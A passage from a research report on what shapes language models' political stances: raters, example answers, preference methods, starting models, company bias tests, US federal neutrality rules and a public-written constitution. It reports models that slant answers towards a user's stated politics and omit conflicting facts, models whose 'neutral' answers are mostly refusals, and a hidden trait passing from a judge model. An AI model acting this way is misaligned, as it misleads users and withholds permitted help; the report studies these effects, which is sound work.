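The comparison suggests that an alignment team's technical decisions can matter more than whether its raters are men or women, but toxicity favours this conclusion because women and men both want less of it. A more efficient method therefore moves the model in a direction both approve of. On abortion, raters may want the model to move in opposite directions. No method of combining their ratings could then satisfy everyone, and the choice of raters could matter much more.

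### Whether neutral conversations carry raters' opinions

Raters might also influence a model's opinions without judging any answers about politics. British raters might prefer a style that the model associates with British writing, and the model might then adopt opinions common in that writing. If this happened, having raters judge only answers about recipes and spreadsheets would not keep their politics out of the model.

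A small experiment at Stanford looked for this effect using the PRISM dataset. The researchers took about 600 comparisons each from participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, using only conversations in which nobody had asked the participants to discuss values or controversial subjects. They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on each country's comparisons, then gave each copy the GlobalOpinionQA questions and measured how closely its answers matched public opinion in each country.

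The raters' nationality made no reliable difference. All four copies were closer to American and British opinion (a similarity of about 0.74) than to Chilean and Mexican opinion (0.70 to 0.72). The researchers also calculated how much closer each copy was to its own raters' country than to the other three:

| Raters' country | Own-country advantage |
|---|---|
| United States | +0.022 |
| United Kingdom | +0.021 |
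| Mexico | −0.016 |
| Chile | −0.033 |

The uncertainty range around every figure included zero. The positive figures for the two English-speaking countries are not evidence of a hidden effect either, because every copy was closer to American and British opinion. A copy trained by Chileans would also have shown an "advantage" for the United States.

The evidence for differences in style was nearly as weak. The copy trained by Americans used more colons and the copy trained by Britons more question marks, but only three of 22 features differed reliably, and chance alone would produce about one. A classifier identified which copy had written an answer 52.7% of the time. Always guessing the American copy would have been right 51.7% of the time, because it had written slightly more of the answers.

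The model was tiny by current standards, with half a billion parameters, and 600 comparisons are very few, so these null results do not rule out the effect in commercial training. They do suggest that the effect is not easy to produce.

Traits can pass between models in a similar way. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave a judge model a favourite animal and had it score lists of invented syllables or numbers written by a second model. The second model sometimes shifted slightly towards the judge's favourite, but they detected no such shift when the judge came from a different model family. People have even less in common with the model they are rating, so the finding is a greater concern for AI feedback than for human feedback.

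### What the example answers contribute

A model's values may come from the people or models that write its example answers, rather than from the raters. Bhatia and colleagues showed in experiments with WildChat and Alpaca that ordinary instruction data can give a model political stances, and they also followed those stances through the later stages of training. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 subjects, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the policy or idea in question, opposed it or stayed neutral. The researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92% of them.

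They measured the effect of a training stage as

drift = share of answers taking a stance after the stage − share before it

Training a Llama model of about three billion parameters on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 0.38. Training the same model on Alpaca raised that share by only 0.01 and increased support for immigration by 0.15. With WildChat, almost all of the shift towards neutrality happened in the first tenth of training.

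This is probably because the answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained to be cautious. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the WildChat items they had classified as neutral and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. So a developer that trains on WildChat may get a model that avoids a subject more often than it explains both sides. The developer also imports decisions that OpenAI's staff and annotators made for a different product.

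### How far preference data can move a model

After training the models on example answers, the team trained them on two public sets of comparisons, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They used direct preference optimization, PPO (the older method, which has a separate reward model) and SimPO, which drops the comparison with the starting model and stops widening the gap once the preferred answer is ahead by a fixed margin.

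Bhatia and colleagues describe the resulting drift as minimal or absent, but its size varied by topic. On abortion, no stance moved by more than 0.13 after training on UltraFeedback. On climate change, support for action rose by 0.20 with PPO and by 0.27 with SimPO. These shifts are smaller than WildChat's effect on immigration but larger than Alpaca's. The claim that example answers set a model's values and preference training doesn't change them is therefore too strong.

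The answers being compared in these datasets usually differed little in stance. To test the effect of a clearer contrast, the researchers had a large Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They marked every supportive answer as preferred in one version of the data and every opposing answer as preferred in the other. Switching between the versions is like replacing raters who all hold one view with raters who all hold the opposite view, while keeping the answers the same.

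With direct preference optimization, the reversal had a large effect. The table shows the change in the share of answers taking the preferred stance, for models that had first learned from WildChat:

| Subject | Llama, trained to support | Llama, trained to oppose | Qwen, trained to support | Qwen, trained to oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.84 | +0.90 | +0.85 | +0.62 |
| Immigration | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.16 |
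| Climate action | +0.44 | +0.57 | +0.37 | +0.08 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the method amplifies a stance the model already favours and only partly moves the model towards a stance it does not favour. The Qwen results fit this conclusion, since support was easier to produce than opposition on all three subjects. The Llama results fit less well, because opposition rose more than support on abortion and climate action. Training on WildChat had made Llama's answers on abortion almost entirely neutral, and the labels then determined which side the answers took.

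These figures are closer to an upper limit on annotators' influence than to an estimate of their usual effect, because real raters disagree, judge many qualities at once and see few pairs of answers that take opposite sides. The experiment shows that raters' opinions can still influence a model after an earlier stage of training. If a developer collected many comparisons that forced annotators to choose a side on abortion, their views could override the neutrality the model had learned from its example answers.

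The other two methods moved the models less. On immigration, PPO changed no stance in Llama by more than 0.08, and training with SimPO to support immigration raised support by 0.15. The researchers attribute this to the design of the methods, such as PPO's penalty for straying from the starting model. But they also used a learning rate 20 times higher for direct preference optimization than for PPO or SimPO. The learning rate controls the size of each training step, so this difference may explain some of the gap. To compare the methods fairly, they would have had to tune each one until the models learned some agreed task equally well with all three.

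The effect of β is another reason not to read the formula for preference optimization too literally. In the formula, a higher β keeps a model closer to its starting point. Bhatia and colleagues found this with PPO, but they report that higher values allowed larger shifts with direct preference optimization. The formula describes a model that has reached the best possible solution, and a model trained for three passes through a dataset may still be far from it.

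### What the starting model contributes

Christian and colleagues trained reward models on identical data and found that they kept some of the preferences of their starting models. They detected this by having reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier study, a reward model built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama favored versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

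To test whether the result depended on the wording of one question, the researchers tried 54 wordings on ten public reward models, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They used a list of words that psychologists associate with "agency", meaning individual goals and ability, or "communion", meaning relationships with other people. Both model families favoured communion. Among the ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma reward models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama ones had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

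The difference was already present before anyone trained a reward model. Gemma and Llama showed the same split in the probabilities they assigned to the words, in both the instruction-tuned and the base models. Annotators cannot have caused it in the base models, so it more likely comes from the text that Google and Meta chose for pretraining, or from some other decision at that stage.

Christian and colleagues also measured the difference by using the formula for preference optimization in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

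r(answer) = β × ln(p / p₀) + a constant

so any two models imply a reward, the one that would turn the first model into the second. Treating Gemma as the starting model and Llama as the trained one shows what someone would have to reward to turn Gemma into Llama. The plain ratio exaggerates differences between words that neither model would ever use, so the researchers weighted it by how likely the models were to say the word:

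score = ½ (p in Gemma + p in Llama) × ln(p in Llama / p in Gemma)

For example, if Llama gave a word a probability of 60% and Gemma gave it 10%, the word's score would be 0.35 × ln 6, or 0.63. A word with probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion would have a larger ratio but a score of almost zero.

A Llama model with three billion parameters and a Gemma model with two billion had 85,517 words and word fragments in common. Among these, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap mostly grew with model size, so using a larger model does not avoid the problem.

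The team then trained its own reward models to see whether more comparisons would remove the gap. With about 77,000 comparisons from one dataset, the gap between the Gemma and Llama models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With another dataset, it faded at around 100,000 comparisons, but a reward model built on Qwen still differed from both. Reward models that other developers had built on Llama and Gemma still showed a clear gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although those developers had used a technique designed to preserve some of the starting model's abilities.

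Two features of the experiment complicate the comparison between the starting model's influence and the annotators'. The team began with versions of Llama and Gemma that Meta and Google had already trained to follow instructions, so those companies' annotators could have contributed to the starting difference, even though the base models had it too. The test also used one-word answers, and two reward models that score "Freedom" and "Love" differently might still give the same scores to two essays about immigration.

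The result still matters for small experiments with raters. The training sets that Ali and colleagues made from each group's ratings had at most a few thousand ratings, and the Stanford ones had about 600 comparisons. In reward models, the influence of the starting model began to fade only with far more data than that. A weak effect of raters in such experiments may partly reflect how little data they provided compared with the text the model had already been trained on.

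### Ranking the influences

The experiments measured different things in different models, so they support only a partial ranking. The table puts their results in the same form, as the difference between two trained models on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Change | Study | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing every preference label | Bhatia and colleagues | Support for immigration | 0.59 |
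| WildChat instead of Alpaca | Bhatia and colleagues | Neutral answers on immigration | 0.37 |
| Direct preference optimization instead of GRPO | Ali and colleagues | Toxicity | 0.139 |
| Every rating instead of a majority vote | Ali and colleagues | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| Liberal instead of conservative raters | Ali and colleagues | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| Female instead of male raters | Ali and colleagues | Toxicity | 0.035 |

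The first two rows are for the small Llama model. Neutrality and toxicity have no common unit, so a difference of 0.37 in neutrality is not ten times as important as a difference of 0.035 in toxicity. Comparisons within one study are safer.

Example answers usually affect a model's stances on disputed subjects more than the standard preference datasets do. Raters can reverse those stances if their comparisons are consistently about which side to take. The training method and the handling of disagreement among raters affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did. Raters' nationality had no detectable effect on the model's opinions when the raters judged only everyday conversations.

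The starting model's influence is harder to rank. It clearly affects a reward model trained on few comparisons, but none of these studies varied the starting model and the raters together and measured the effect of each on political answers. The ranking may also depend on the subject. Olmo 3 already leaned towards a larger welfare state before alignment training, while Bladon and Bent found that Qwen acquired its preference for China afterwards.

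The ranking does not include the annotators' instructions. Everyone in the study by Ali and colleagues read the same definitions of toxicity and emotional awareness, and in the immigration experiment a rule reversed the labels, rather than people following a manual.

### A decisive experiment

A better test would vary the raters, their instructions, the example answers and the starting model in one experiment. Two versions of each would give 16 combinations. One version of the instructions might tell raters to use their own judgement, and the other might define a fair answer in detail. If liberal and conservative raters produced different models under the first version but the same model under the second, the alignment team's detailed instructions would be shaping the model more than the raters' politics.

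The researchers would also need to recruit several separate pools of raters from each side. Three liberal and three conservative pools, each used with both sets of instructions, both sets of example answers and both starting models, would require 48 trained models. The differences between models from pools on the same side would show how much variation to expect from chance. The researchers could attribute only the additional difference between models from opposite sides to political values.

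Every pool of raters should compare the same answers, including some that argue clearly for each side and some that are balanced. Without that range, raters would have little opportunity to express a stance. The final test should use open questions rather than forced choices.

Liberals and conservatives should then judge the trained models' answers without knowing whose ratings trained which model. If each side found the model trained on its own ratings fairer, a score from a single judge such as GPT-4o-mini would hide that disagreement, which would be the most important result. If both sides found the same model fairer, they would share a standard of fairness on those questions, even though their ratings had produced different models.

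## How users, companies and governments judge neutrality

Researchers can find out which answers liberals and conservatives consider fair by showing people answers from existing models, without training new ones. Companies have also written their own tests of political bias, and since 2025 the US government has required the language models it buys to be neutral.

### Slant as Americans see it

Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers, without naming the models, and asked which way the answers leaned. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations, about 18 per person.

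Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. That ratio means little, because Google's average was statistically indistinguishable from neutral, and a small error in a number so close to zero would change the ratio greatly.

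Democrats noticed slant even in answers that leaned their way, which suggests that people don't simply call an answer neutral whenever it suits them. But Democrats and Republicans disagreed about the size of the slant, so a company that adjusted its model until Democrats saw none would probably leave Republicans dissatisfied.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round with models released by late summer 2025. On average, people saw every major model except Google's Gemini as noticeably left-leaning. They placed Grok furthest to the left, although its owner, Elon Musk, campaigns against "woke" AI. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models.

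One of the original questions was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from Alibaba replied that abolishing it would promote fairness and show that human life is always valuable. It did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and people saw the answer as left-leaning. When the researchers told a Google model to be neutral, it gave arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

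Such instructions reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans, and people rated the resulting answers higher in quality. The neutral answers also contained more words such as "complex", "balance" and "sides". Some of the improvement may come from these words, which signal neutrality even if the arguments haven't changed. Researchers could test this by adding the words to an answer without changing its arguments.

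Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that scored as unslanted, ahead of answers that favoured their own party. Hall concludes that Americans on balance want neutral answers to contentious questions. If the same people rated both slant and quality, however, those who liked an answer may have been less inclined to call it slanted, which could explain part of the pattern.

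Hall treats perceived neutrality as one goal among others. People may see a correct answer as biased or a wrong one as neutral, and a habit of neutrality can favour the status quo. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Musk's tweeting of memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini left it to each person to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer, but developers still have to decide on which other questions a model should take a side.

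### Approval from each side

Asking which party an answer favours does not show whether either side approves of it, since a refusal may favour neither side and satisfy neither. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore tested Stray's standard of maximum equal approval with 7,434 Americans on 20 divisive issues. They also filled a gap in the original definition. An answer now qualifies only if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's, and the most neutral answer is the qualifying one with the smallest difference in approval between the sides. An answer with 75% approval from one side and 62% from the other therefore beats one with 60% from each.

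The researchers adapted 200 prompts from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral questions to angry partisan ones. They collected the default answers of five models and had GPT-5.4 write three more answers to each prompt, one for each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each. Participants stated their own position on four issues, read one answer about each, and rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response". The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1:

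| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

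Each side's approval fell by only 0.06 when answers were balanced instead of arguing its own case. The drop was larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%, and moving police funding to social services, where liberals' approval fell by 14%. Some people objected to hearing the other side at all, including one participant who wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

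Liberals and conservatives approved of Grok's default answers almost equally, but mainly because neither side liked them much. On 19 of the 20 issues, another answer would have pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. Grok's average also combines opposite leanings, since liberals preferred its answers on abortion and universal basic income while conservatives preferred those on deportation and transgender athletes. A model can appear neutral overall and still lean one way or the other on most questions people ask.

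When the researchers asked whether an answer was fair, people rated an answer that argued their own side about as highly as a balanced one. This is encouraging for companies that want to offer balanced answers, since users would lose little. But if a company's annotators mostly agree with one another, they could honestly give one-sided answers high marks for fairness, and the company's data would show no sign of a problem.

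The sides also changed from issue to issue. Opinions about labour unions and the death penalty only loosely followed the general divide between liberals and conservatives, so a test that measures only which party an answer favours could miss a slant on these subjects.

### Wikipedia's editors and crowdworkers

Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy tells editors, among other things, not to present opinions as facts and to prefer nonjudgmental language. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models apply this policy as editors do, using sentences from before and after editors corrected them for breaking it.

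Three models, ChatGPT 3.5, Mistral-Medium and GPT-4, first classified sentences as neutral or biased. They were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving them the policy's full text or ten of the editors' past decisions did not significantly improve any model's accuracy. The models also applied the same written rule differently. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the sentences biased, although only half were, while Mistral-Medium called too many neutral. All three models are now old, and current ones may agree with editors more often.

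Some mistakes were misreadings. For example, the models marked a sentence as biased because it contained the word "hypocrite", although the sentence only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite.

GPT-4 then rewrote biased sentences. It removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but the editors had removed only 37% of the words it removed. Editors mostly deleted words, often just one, while GPT-4 mostly added words.

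After reading an introduction to neutral language on Wikipedia and practising on three examples, 147 American crowdworkers compared GPT-4's rewrites with editors' rewrites without knowing which was which. They judged GPT-4's version more neutral about 70% of the time, even though the models had done badly when editors' decisions were the standard.

The crowdworkers may have been responding partly to style, since they also found GPT-4's versions more fluent. They also saw only single sentences, whereas an editor could read the whole article and its sources. But in some cases the researchers thought GPT-4 had followed the policy more faithfully than the editors. For example, an article stated that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. An editor changed this to "treats", which is more confident, while GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version.

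### Answers that change with the user

In all these studies, people saw answers generated without information about their politics. Researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil tested what happens when a model has that information. They questioned 21 models about Brazilian political issues three times, once without describing the user, once with the user described as left-wing and once as right-wing.

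La Banca (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* that, with no information about the user, 20 of the 21 models fell to the left of the midpoint on the researchers' scale, some only slightly, while Grok 4.1 fell to the right. When told the user's politics, all 21 moved towards the user's position. Google's Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano moved most, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B least. The answers differed more on public safety and the economy than on corruption, justice and democratic institutions. They left out facts and opinions that conflicted with the user's views, though what they said was not factually wrong.

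If a model gave left-wing and right-wing users answers close to their own opinions, both groups might call the answers fair, and a company that surveyed them might never notice that the answers differed. Fisher and colleagues would count this as reflective neutrality, one of their eight ways to approximate neutrality. The Brazilian researchers fear that it creates echo chambers.

The Brazilian team suggests that preference training may teach models to agree with people, because raters tend to reward agreement. The team did not test this explanation, but it found that model size alone could not account for the differences between models.

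### How companies test their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias within five weeks of each other, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) in October and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) in November:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic approached from five political angles | 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with opposing political perspectives in each pair |
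| What the test measures | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, refusing without a valid reason | Helping equally with both requests, acknowledging opposing arguments, refusing |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with checks by Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 |
| Source of the disputes | US party platforms and cultural issues | Mainly current US politics |

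OpenAI's test scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in actual use show signs of political bias. That is a share of all replies, including those about recipes and code. If one reply in 1,000 concerned politics, 0.01% of all replies would equal a tenth of the political ones.

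Under the grader's instructions, an answer that omits a perspective counts as biased only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and a refusal does so only if OpenAI's Model Spec does not justify it. OpenAI's staff have therefore already decided which viewpoints are legitimate and which refusals are acceptable. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", but does not specify whose consensus matters.

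On Anthropic's main measure, even-handedness, the scores were:

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic tested Claude with a system prompt that tells it to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt, because it used system prompts only where they were public. It notes that system prompts can appreciably affect the results, so small differences in the table mean little.

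Grok scored 96% on Anthropic's test, while Hall's respondents placed xAI's model furthest to the left. The two may have used different versions, but both results could be right even for the same version. Anthropic asked models for help with opposing tasks, such as writing an essay arguing for each party's health policy. Hall's survey used the models' default answers to questions that favored neither side. A model could write equally good essays for both parties and still give a liberal answer when not asked to take a side.

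Llama's low score depends partly on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them only remarked that the issue was complex. Claude, using the same instructions, marked such pairs down because one side had not received real help.

The two graders still agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Anthropic takes this as evidence that models are more consistent than people. But consistent graders can make the same mistake. Hall reports that models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of Americans reading the same answers, and argues that the public will not trust companies that grade themselves.

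Anthropic also trains Claude towards much the same goals that it tests for. Since early 2024, its training has rewarded traits such as answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. A good score therefore shows that the training achieved what Anthropic wanted, but not whether people outside the company would want the same.

Anthropic has assessed political bias in each of its models since February 2025 and gives the subject its own section in a system card, the report that accompanies a model's release. Its standards on political bias apply to its own chat product. Other companies that build on Claude can set it up to reflect their own values if they follow Anthropic's usage policy.

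### The federal standard

Anthropic released its test as the Trump administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) noted. President Trump had signed an executive order on 23 July 2025 called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, which covers language models that federal agencies buy.

*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes the order's two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and to indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments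 or can readily find them.

Calling DEI a dogma takes a side. Stray and colleagues included DEI among their 20 issues because Americans are divided over it, and their balanced answers gave supporters and opponents a paragraph each. An official who regards DEI as a dogma could object even to those answers. DEI is the only dogma the order names, and conservatives commonly criticise it, although the words "such as" leave room for other kinds of dogma.

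The word "intentionally" narrows the rule considerably, limiting it to neutrality of aim, in Patten's terms. A developer whose model leans left because of its pretraining text, or because of annotators chosen for other reasons, has not encoded that lean intentionally. The perception studies measure how readers perceive answers, so they cannot show whether a company broke this part of the order.

In December 2025, the budget office told agencies how to carry out the order. Its director, Vought (2025), described the aim as outputs "free from harmful ideological biases or social agendas" in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Applying that standard requires someone to decide which biases are harmful. Vendors must measure and disclose political bias in their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government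 contracts*. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies, as Mondaq's *In bid to ban woke AI, White House imposes transparency requirements* explains. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts little scrutiny.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, then tried to write the principles into contracts. Its draft would have required suppliers to prove compliance and submit to government tests, and those that failed could have lost their contracts. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, called the draft hard to implement, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The group said that the standards were vague and that models cannot be perfectly accurate because they produce probable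 answers. It wanted the contracts to require only commercially reasonable efforts. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections in August.

GSA issued its clause at the start of October, ahead of formal rulemaking. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, gives 19 October as the effective date and says the clause includes some changes that industry groups had requested. According to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice. On 20 October, the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory. It supplied templates for requesting documents from vendors and writing the principles into contracts, and each part of the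 department can adapt the templates to the risks of a purchase.

### Problems for a government tester

Anyone who checks a model against these principles has to choose a test, and small choices can decide the result. The Taiwanese report also describes a 2026 Washington Post analysis of about 29 sensitive topics. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time, gave both sides 47% of the time, and never gave only right-leaning arguments.

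*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a rerun of the test on ChatGPT. The results were similar with the newspaper's instructions, which limited answers to 30 words. Without the limit, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62%. Without any of the newspaper's instructions, it fell to 34%.

The original test limited answers to thirty words, which left little room for two sides, so it mostly measured which side the model chose when it could fit only one. That choice reflects a real leaning, but users rarely impose such a limit. A government tester could find the same model heavily or moderately slanted depending on the answer length allowed.

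The author also objected to questions that paired a mainstream position with a fringe one, such as a question about military conquest. The author proposed keeping only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This rule clearly defines what counts as contested, but it depends entirely on the opinions of two American parties.

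### Whether governments should set such rules

Governments expect civil servants to serve whichever party wins an election, and supporters of the order can argue that software doing similar work should meet the same standard. The order limits what agencies buy but not what companies offer other customers, and it lets officials request a one-sided answer when they need one. The perception studies also give the order some support, since both Democrats and Republicans saw a left-wing slant in most companies' models.

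A large customer can also obtain information that companies do not publish. The Pentagon's buyers, for example, must now get enough information from a contractor to judge whether its model complies. This information could partly explain how the model acquired its leanings, though documents submitted for a contract may not become public.

Companies face a penalty under a standard they cannot reliably interpret. Hall writes that the administration's effort does not yet offer guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias, or on how to avoid government censorship. A company that fears for its contracts may try to please the officials who judge it, whatever the text requires. Trump called Anthropic a radical-left, woke company after it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. That dispute was about military use, not slanted answers, so companies may be called woke for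 reasons other than their models' answers.

China's rules require companies to uphold an official set of values, while the American order requires contractors not to favour values the president rejects. The American rule is much narrower because it applies only to government purchases, not to every public service. In both countries, officials decide which values need special treatment.

From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required licensed American broadcast stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. According to Hall, many people believe that stations responded by avoiding controversy. AI contractors could likewise avoid controversy by training models to refuse political questions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests would penalize unjustified refusals, but a vendor that evaluates itself could choose a test that doesn't.

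The disclosure requirements are easier to defend than the ban on favouring dogmas, because supporters and opponents of DEI can agree on whether a company has handed over its test results, but probably not on whether an answer about DEI is dogmatic.

### Replacing the judges

Some of these verdicts would survive a considerable change in who is judging. In Stray and colleagues' results, let L be the share of a panel on the liberal side, and suppose that the panel simply averages everyone's approval. The scores are then

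balanced answer = 0.68 + 0.01L

GPT-5.4's default answer = 0.60 + 0.12L

answer arguing the conservative side = 0.74 − 0.26L

The balanced answer beats all seven others as long as liberals make up between about 22% and 73% of the panel. Above that range, GPT-5.4's default answer beats the balanced one, and below that range, the answer arguing the conservative side does. A representative American panel would fall within the range on many issues, but a small group of annotators recruited in one city might not. Comparing liberals' and conservatives' approval separately keeps the panel's makeup from deciding which answer wins.

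Replacing Americans with people elsewhere would be a bigger change. Americans saw the Alibaba model's argument against the death penalty as left-leaning, but people in a country that abolished it decades ago might find the argument ordinary. In the Brazilian study, most models also fell left of centre on Brazilian issues, which is limited evidence that the leftward lean is not only an American perception. But its researchers chose the scale and its midpoint, and a different scale could move some of the models that were close to the midpoint.

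In the Wikipedia study, editors had treated their own rewrites as neutral, but crowdworkers usually preferred GPT-4's. In Anthropic's test, most individual verdicts stayed the same when GPT-5 replaced Claude as the grader. The switch made the most difference for Llama, the lowest-scoring model.

The federal standard depends on who holds office as well as who runs the test. A later president could keep the requirement for nonpartisan tools but replace DEI with another example, such as Christian nationalism. Officials might then reject a model their predecessors had approved, even if its answers had not changed.

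## Attempts to train models on a wider or different group

If annotators and alignment teams shape a model's values, consulting other people should produce a different model. Several teams have tried this since 2023, some to give the public a say in how assistants behave and others to make models fit the values of particular countries.

### A constitution from the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group in San Francisco, ran an early experiment of this kind. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The sample matched the population in age, gender, income and region. It excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

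Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution, and participants contributed 1,127 more. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and rules that this kind of training cannot implement, such as one requiring the AI to report illegal activity.

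Polis's standard method sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. The researchers then scored each statement:

group-aware consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

Group-aware consensus multiplies the groups' support rates, so a statement scores low if either group objects, even a small one. Suppose two-thirds of the participants are in group A and the rest are in group B. A statement supported by 98% of group A and 70% of group B has 89% support overall but scores only 0.69. A statement supported by 86% of each group scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second would enter the constitution, although fewer people support it. Stray's maximum equal approval also counts the sides separately, but group-aware consensus allows more inequality between them. For example, a statement supported by all of one group and 75%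 of the other would score 0.75 and pass.

Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too.

Participants mostly agreed with each other. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for disabled people. More than half of its principles described behaviour to encourage, such as friendliness, while Anthropic's concentrated on behaviour to avoid.

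### What the public's principles changed

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. Both models learned from the same human ratings of helpfulness, so the experiment changed who supplied the written principles but not who rated the answers.

The two models did equally well on general knowledge and mathematics. The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a social bias test, and the difference was comparatively large on disability. It also refused less often on some subjects. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept that the landing happened, while the other model refused to answer. Two of the researchers had written such prompts to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how often the models differed in ordinary use.

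On political survey questions, the public's model was no closer to conservatives, relative to liberals, than the other model was. Although a representative sample of Americans had shaped it, its answers were two to three percentage points less similar to the opinions of every political group, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had asked for an impartial assistant, and people can want that without wanting one that shares their opinions. A developer who hopes to represent the public has to decide whether to collect people's opinions or their preferences about how an assistant should behave.

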